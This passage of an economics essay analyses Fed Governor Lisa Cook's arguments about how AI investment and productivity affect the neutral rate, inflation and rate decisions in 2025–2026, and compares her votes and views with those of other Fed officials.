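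This is somewhat at odds with Cook's greatest hope for AI, which is that it will make research itself more productive. If it does, as she expects, then in Romer's model growth stays permanently higher, and so does the neutral rate. The rate could still fall from its peak when the buildout ends. For example, if the buildout adds 1 percentage point to a neutral rate of 0.5 percent and faster growth adds another 0.5 points, the rate would peak at 2 percent and later settle at 1 percent. Cook did not say whether she expected the rate to return all the way to its pre-pandemic level.

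She also gave a reason that does not depend on growth. The transition could lower the neutral rate if it increases income inequality, because well-off consumers would receive a larger share of income. The usual explanation is that they save more of each extra dollar. If $100 billion a year moves from workers who spend 90 cents of each extra dollar to shareholders who spend 50 cents, consumer spending falls by $40 billion, and interest rates must be lower to keep everyone employed. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats all households as one.

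Inequality would lower the neutral rate only if the shift in income lasted and other spending did not replace what was lost. Replacement spending could come from the government borrowing to support displaced workers, or from shareholders investing their profits in new businesses. So far, the well-off have kept spending. In Miami, Cook described a "two speed" economy in which spending by high-income households grew robustly while spending by poorer ones stagnated. Later in the year, she said that stock-market gains linked to AI were adding to demand.

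The inequality argument also limits Cook's claim about unemployment. A shift of income toward savers weakens demand, which lowers the neutral rate. If the Fed then kept its policy rate unchanged, policy would become tighter and some of the unemployed would be out of work for lack of spending, whether or not AI had taken their old jobs. Cook's warning against rate cuts is therefore most convincing while the buildout keeps demand strong. If the buildout fades and displaced workers are still poorer, the same rise in unemployment could justify the lower rates she now doubts would help.

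## Why Cook waits for evidence, and where other Fed officials differ

At a panel in Boston in August 2025, Cook warned that anyone considering an inflationary trade policy should bear in mind that "AI productivity gains may not come fast enough" to offset the inflation. She did not name a policy, but American Banker noted in *Fed's Cook warns against assuming AI will counter inflation* that Trump administration officials were promoting AI's benefits at the time, and that many of them also backed higher tariffs. Many businesses had told Cook that they were putting off long-term investments but going ahead with AI, which AI companies thought might bring the productivity gains sooner. Cook still thought it was easy to overestimate how large the gains would be and how soon they would come.

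An early interest rate cut carries the same risk because it raises demand within a year or two, and nobody knows whether AI will have raised supply enough to match by then.

### The premises of her argument

Cook's case against cutting rates in anticipation of gains from AI rests on three premises. The gains are likely, but nobody knows how large they will be or when they will arrive. Inflation has been above 2 percent for more than five years, so firms and workers may come to treat high inflation as normal. And if the Fed cut rates and the gains did not appear, the mistake would be hard to undo.

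The second premise describes a danger that had not occurred by the summer of 2026. In July Cook said that firms' decisions about prices and wages may depend more on past inflation than on its cause. She did not think the public's stable inflation expectations allowed the Fed to relax. They reassured her only because they showed that people trusted the Fed to do what was necessary, and "they do not tell us what those policy actions need to be". The Fed can't use stable expectations as a reason to do nothing if they are stable because the public expects it to act.

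The invented figures from the earlier example, in which each percentage point of slack lowers inflation by 0.3 points, can illustrate the third premise. Suppose the Fed cuts rates too early and unemployment stays one point below the natural rate for a year, which adds 0.3 points to inflation. If people still expect 2 percent inflation, the extra 0.3 points disappear when the Fed reverses the cut. If people instead expect last year's inflation rate, the 0.3 points remain. Removing them takes a year with unemployment one point above the natural rate, which means about 1.7 million more people out of work.

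Even in that case, the correction eliminates only as many jobs as the mistake created. Cook's stronger claim, that entrenched inflation would be "much harder for us to attack", is true only if inflation comes down more slowly than it went up. The level of inflation gives her a better argument. When inflation is 3.6 percent, keeping rates too high at least moves it toward the target, while keeping them too low moves it further away. At 2 percent the two mistakes would do about equal harm, so her case for waiting weakens as inflation falls.

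### From holding rates to dissenting

While Cook waited for evidence about AI, the FOMC cut its policy rate from a range of 4.25 to 4.5 percent in July 2025 to a range of 3.5 to 3.75 percent by the spring of 2026, and she did not dissent from any of the cuts. She had reason to worry about jobs. In Boston she had noted that employers added only 73,000 workers in July 2025, and that large downward revisions to earlier figures were typical of turning points. She later compared the dual mandate to a seesaw that had tilted slightly toward the risks to employment in mid-2025. Cutting rates to protect jobs was consistent with her view of AI because it did not depend on future productivity gains.

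During 2026 the seesaw tipped the other way.

| Date in 2026 | PCE inflation over 12 months | Cook's position |
|---|---|---|
| May 27 | 3.8% (April, estimate) | Hold, but be ready to move either way |
| July 15 | 3.7% (June, estimate) | Inflation risks outweigh employment risks |
| August 5 | 3.7% (June) | Little time left to wait |
| September 16 | 3.4% (August, released September 30) | Votes for a quarter-point increase |
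| October 1 | 3.4% (August) | AI is a top inflation risk for 2027 |
| October 28 | 3.6% (September, analysts' forecast) | Dissents in favor of another quarter-point increase |
| November 20 | 3.6% (September, analysts' forecast) | Delay could require larger increases later |

In May Cook expected inflation to start falling again without a rate increase. She voted to hold in June because the effects of tariffs and of the conflict in the Middle East should, in theory, have been short-lived. In August she named three developments that might still make an increase unnecessary: the tariff increases would drop out of the 12-month inflation rate, forecasters expected oil prices to fall, and chip supply would catch up with demand from the AI buildout. But she said that after five years of high inflation, the Fed did not have the "luxury" of waiting as long as it otherwise might.

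Saphir reported that the September increase was unanimous. Cook had promised to act if inflation did not fall, yet she voted for the increase when inflation was lower than it had been in May. One explanation is that the August figure of 3.4 percent came out two weeks after the vote. Another is that cheaper energy accounted for much of the improvement. Reuters' *Fed has time to calibrate rate hikes, Daly says* (2026) reported that underlying inflation had not cooled as many policymakers had expected. Still, Cook had never said how much disinflation would be enough, so nobody could have predicted her vote from the data alone.

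Leaving the policy rate unchanged while inflation rises also loosens policy. In mid-2025 the middle of the Fed's range was 4.375 percent and inflation had recently been as low as 2.3 percent, so the inflation-adjusted rate was about 2.1 percent. By May 2026 the middle of the range was 3.625 percent and inflation was 3.8 percent, which made the inflation-adjusted rate slightly negative. Cuts explain only 0.75 points of this drop of about 2.25 points. The rest came from higher inflation. After the September increase the inflation-adjusted rate was still only about 0.3 percent. (The drop is smaller if borrowers and lenders expected the jump in energy prices to pass.)

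On October 1 Cook questioned a rule that central banks have long followed. The Fed used to "look through" supply shocks, leaving interest rates alone, because higher rates cannot produce more oil or end a war but can put people out of work. She said such shocks had become more frequent and their effects surprisingly persistent, so the best response might now be different. Suppose a new shock each year adds 1 percentage point to inflation and then fades. Although each shock is temporary, inflation will stay at 3 percent and never return to 2 percent if the central bank looks through them all.

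Three days earlier, she had said that using interest rates to fight price increases in narrow sectors could be a mistake. On October 1, she suggested that the right response might depend on which prices are rising, which would make the two statements compatible.

At the end of October Cook voted against the committee for the first time. She and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted another quarter-point increase, but the other ten members voted to keep the target range for interest rates at 3.75 to 4 percent. No governor and regional bank president had dissented on the same side for 34 years (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). At the time, President Trump, who wanted lower rates, was trying to fire Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The Supreme Court had sided with her over his earlier attempt to remove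 her (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*).

Cook explained her dissent on November 20 in Santiago, Chile. She said inflation figures since September had given her too little evidence of a lasting decline. If the Fed fell behind, she said, it might need more and larger rate increases later, which would strain the financial system and hurt households. The Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026) reported these remarks in *Fed Governor Cook: further rate increases needed immediately*. She also argued that the existing interest rate range did too little to hold back the AI investment boom, according to another Chinese report, Yang's (2026) *Fed Governor Cook defends her October dissent*.

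AI investment is an awkward reason to raise rates, because a further increase might restrain homebuyers more than AI companies. Her case is stronger on total demand. In the same speech, she described growth as strong and accelerating, the labor market as solid, and financial conditions as loose. If she was right on all three, the economy could withstand a further increase regardless of what AI companies did.

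### The case for acting before the data are in

Irwin wrote in September that Warsh has described AI's productivity gains as a positive supply shock that would let the economy grow faster without inflation. If Warsh is right, the Fed could keep rates lower than it otherwise would, and waiting for proof would hold back output and employment. Suppose AI raises annual growth in potential output by 1 percentage point, but the Fed does not notice for two years and holds demand to its old path. In a $30 trillion economy, output would then be about $600 billion a year below potential, and fewer people would have jobs than could have had them.

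Productivity figures take years to settle, so an official who waits for confirmed data will cut rates late, and the cuts will then take months to work. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said at the August 2025 panel that policy should suit "where the economy is going, not where it's been". She was talking about the outlook in general, but the principle applies to AI.

High interest rates could even delay the productivity gains from AI. Ordinary companies often borrow to pay for the retraining and equipment that AI requires. If high rates discourage them from borrowing while the largest technology firms keep building data centers, the construction will add to demand long before AI raises productivity across the economy.

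Cook's position answers part of this well. The Fed does not need to measure AI's contribution to productivity before it responds. If AI is lowering costs, inflation should fall, and the Fed gets new inflation figures every month. Through the autumn of 2026, those figures showed little sign of this. But an oil shock could hide AI's effect, and some people may already have lost their jobs by the time inflation falls.

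A positive supply shock is also not enough to support Warsh's case. If AI has raised the neutral rate too, as Cook thinks it may have, keeping the policy rate low because of higher potential output could overstimulate the economy.

### What the 1990s show

The best precedent for acting early is Alan Greenspan's decision in 1996 not to raise rates. Unemployment was low enough that many economists expected inflation to pick up, and official figures showed weak productivity growth. Greenspan suspected the figures were wrong. Companies were earning high profits without raising prices much, even though pay was rising, which made sense only if workers were producing more per hour than the statistics showed. The Fed kept the policy rate at 5.25 percent until March 1997 and then raised it by only a quarter point that year. Unemployment fell to about 4 percent by the end of 1999 with inflation still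 low, and later data confirmed the productivity boom.

Cook cited Greenspan's insight in 2024, so she accepts that a policymaker can sometimes spot productivity gains before they show up in the data. But the 1996 episode gives less support to rate cuts in 2026. Inflation in 1996 was about 2 percent, so Greenspan could wait without letting it drift further from where the Fed wanted it. He was also resisting a rate increase, which takes less confidence in a productivity boom than cutting rates when inflation is well above target.

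He also had indirect evidence in strong profits, rising pay and slowing inflation. An official in 2026 could look for the same signs, but inflation was not slowing, and chip companies' profits might reflect shortages instead of efficiency.

The Fed had raised the policy rate to 6.5 percent by May 2000, while productivity was still growing quickly. The 1990s therefore support the claim that a productivity boom can let unemployment fall further than expected, but not that it calls for permanently lower rates.

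### Warsh's questions and his task force

As chairman, Warsh has sounded less certain than his supply-shock argument suggests. On August 28, 2026, at Jackson Hole, he called AI "potentially a new factor of production", which would put it alongside labor and capital. He then asked whether it would cause a "significant, sustained rise in productivity across the economy", and if so, when. Cook leaves the same questions open in her first premise.

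He also linked the AI investment surge to inflation when he spoke in Bangkok in October, according to Almazora (2026) in *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*. In November, he warned that AI investment might disappoint and cause a slowdown. That risk is a reason for lower rates separate from his supply-shock case, and Cook could accept it too.

Warsh has asked a task force to examine what AI means for monetary policy and make recommendations by the end of 2026. Its members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma, and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave to work with Anthropic, an AI company. All three have ties to the industry, so they should know the technology well, but they may also share the industry's optimism about how quickly businesses will adopt it. Jones provides some balance because he is known for research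 showing that new ideas have become harder to find, which is also the main problem for Cook's own long-run optimism.

### Similar views of AI, different votes

By late 2026 Fed officials disagreed less about AI than about how fast to raise rates. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, is the clearest example. According to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026), he said on November 19 that AI investment was adding to demand and inflation, and in a separate speech he called the timing and scale of the productivity gains uncertain. His views on AI resemble Cook's, but he voted to hold rates in October, when she voted to raise them.

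According to Yang's account of the minutes of that meeting, officials who favored a pause wanted more data before raising rates again, and some thought gaps between increases did no harm as long as investors understood that rates were still heading up. Warsh said after the meeting that the Fed's "monetary medicine" was "starting to work some". Cook agreed that the Fed should go by the evidence, but she thought the evidence already justified another increase.

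Mary Daly is closer to Warsh's original argument, but only about AI's future effects. On November 12 she said AI was not having an outsized effect on inflation or jobs, but that this could change in the next few years if it raised productivity as she expected. She thought the inflation problem was no reason to "completely ignore" the chance that AI would bring disinflation. She still leaned toward further rate increases because price pressures were spreading from energy and goods to services. But she thought the Fed had time to judge how far to go because higher bond yields were already restraining the economy.

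John Williams, president of the New York Fed, disagreed more directly with Cook about AI's effect on prices. He said on November 23 that AI, tariffs and geopolitical conflicts were raising the prices of some goods, but that there was "little evidence" of significant spillovers into broader and more persistent inflation. Reuters' *Fed's Williams says inflation still too high, signals more rate hikes possible* (2026) added that his comments suggested he favored a rate increase in December anyway, though in late September he had seen "no urgency" for one. Williams expected inflation to end 2026 at 3.5 percent, fall to just above 2 percent in 2027 and reach the target in 2028, so he may have been more confident than Cook that it would come down.

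Austan Goolsbee, like Cook, blamed AI for some of the high inflation. Almazora (2026) reported in *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* that officials increasingly treated the boom as a lasting source of price pressure. If the pressure does last, ignoring it when setting rates becomes harder to defend.

Hammack wanted higher rates before Cook did, and dissented in July, when Cook was still willing to wait. In November she said policy needed to become restrictive, which implies that it was not yet above neutral, but she preferred steady small increases because they would be easier for businesses and households to manage. Reuters' *Fed's Hammack signals support for gradual rate-hike path* (2026) contrasted her with Christopher Waller, who seemed to favor a half-point increase in December. Waller had voted for a cut in July 2025. His reversal is hard to attribute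 to a new view of AI, since inflation had risen by more than a percentage point in the meantime.

An official's vote can be a poor guide to their view of AI, as with Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed. In April 2026 he, Hammack and Lorie Logan of the Dallas Fed objected to language in the FOMC's statement that hinted at rate cuts. In October he voted with the majority to hold rates. Neither vote required him to take a position on when AI will make workers more productive.

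Investors widely expected a quarter-point increase at the Fed's next meeting on December 8–9. They thought the Fed was more likely to raise rates again in January than to raise them by half a point at once. Cook did not say in Santiago which she would prefer.
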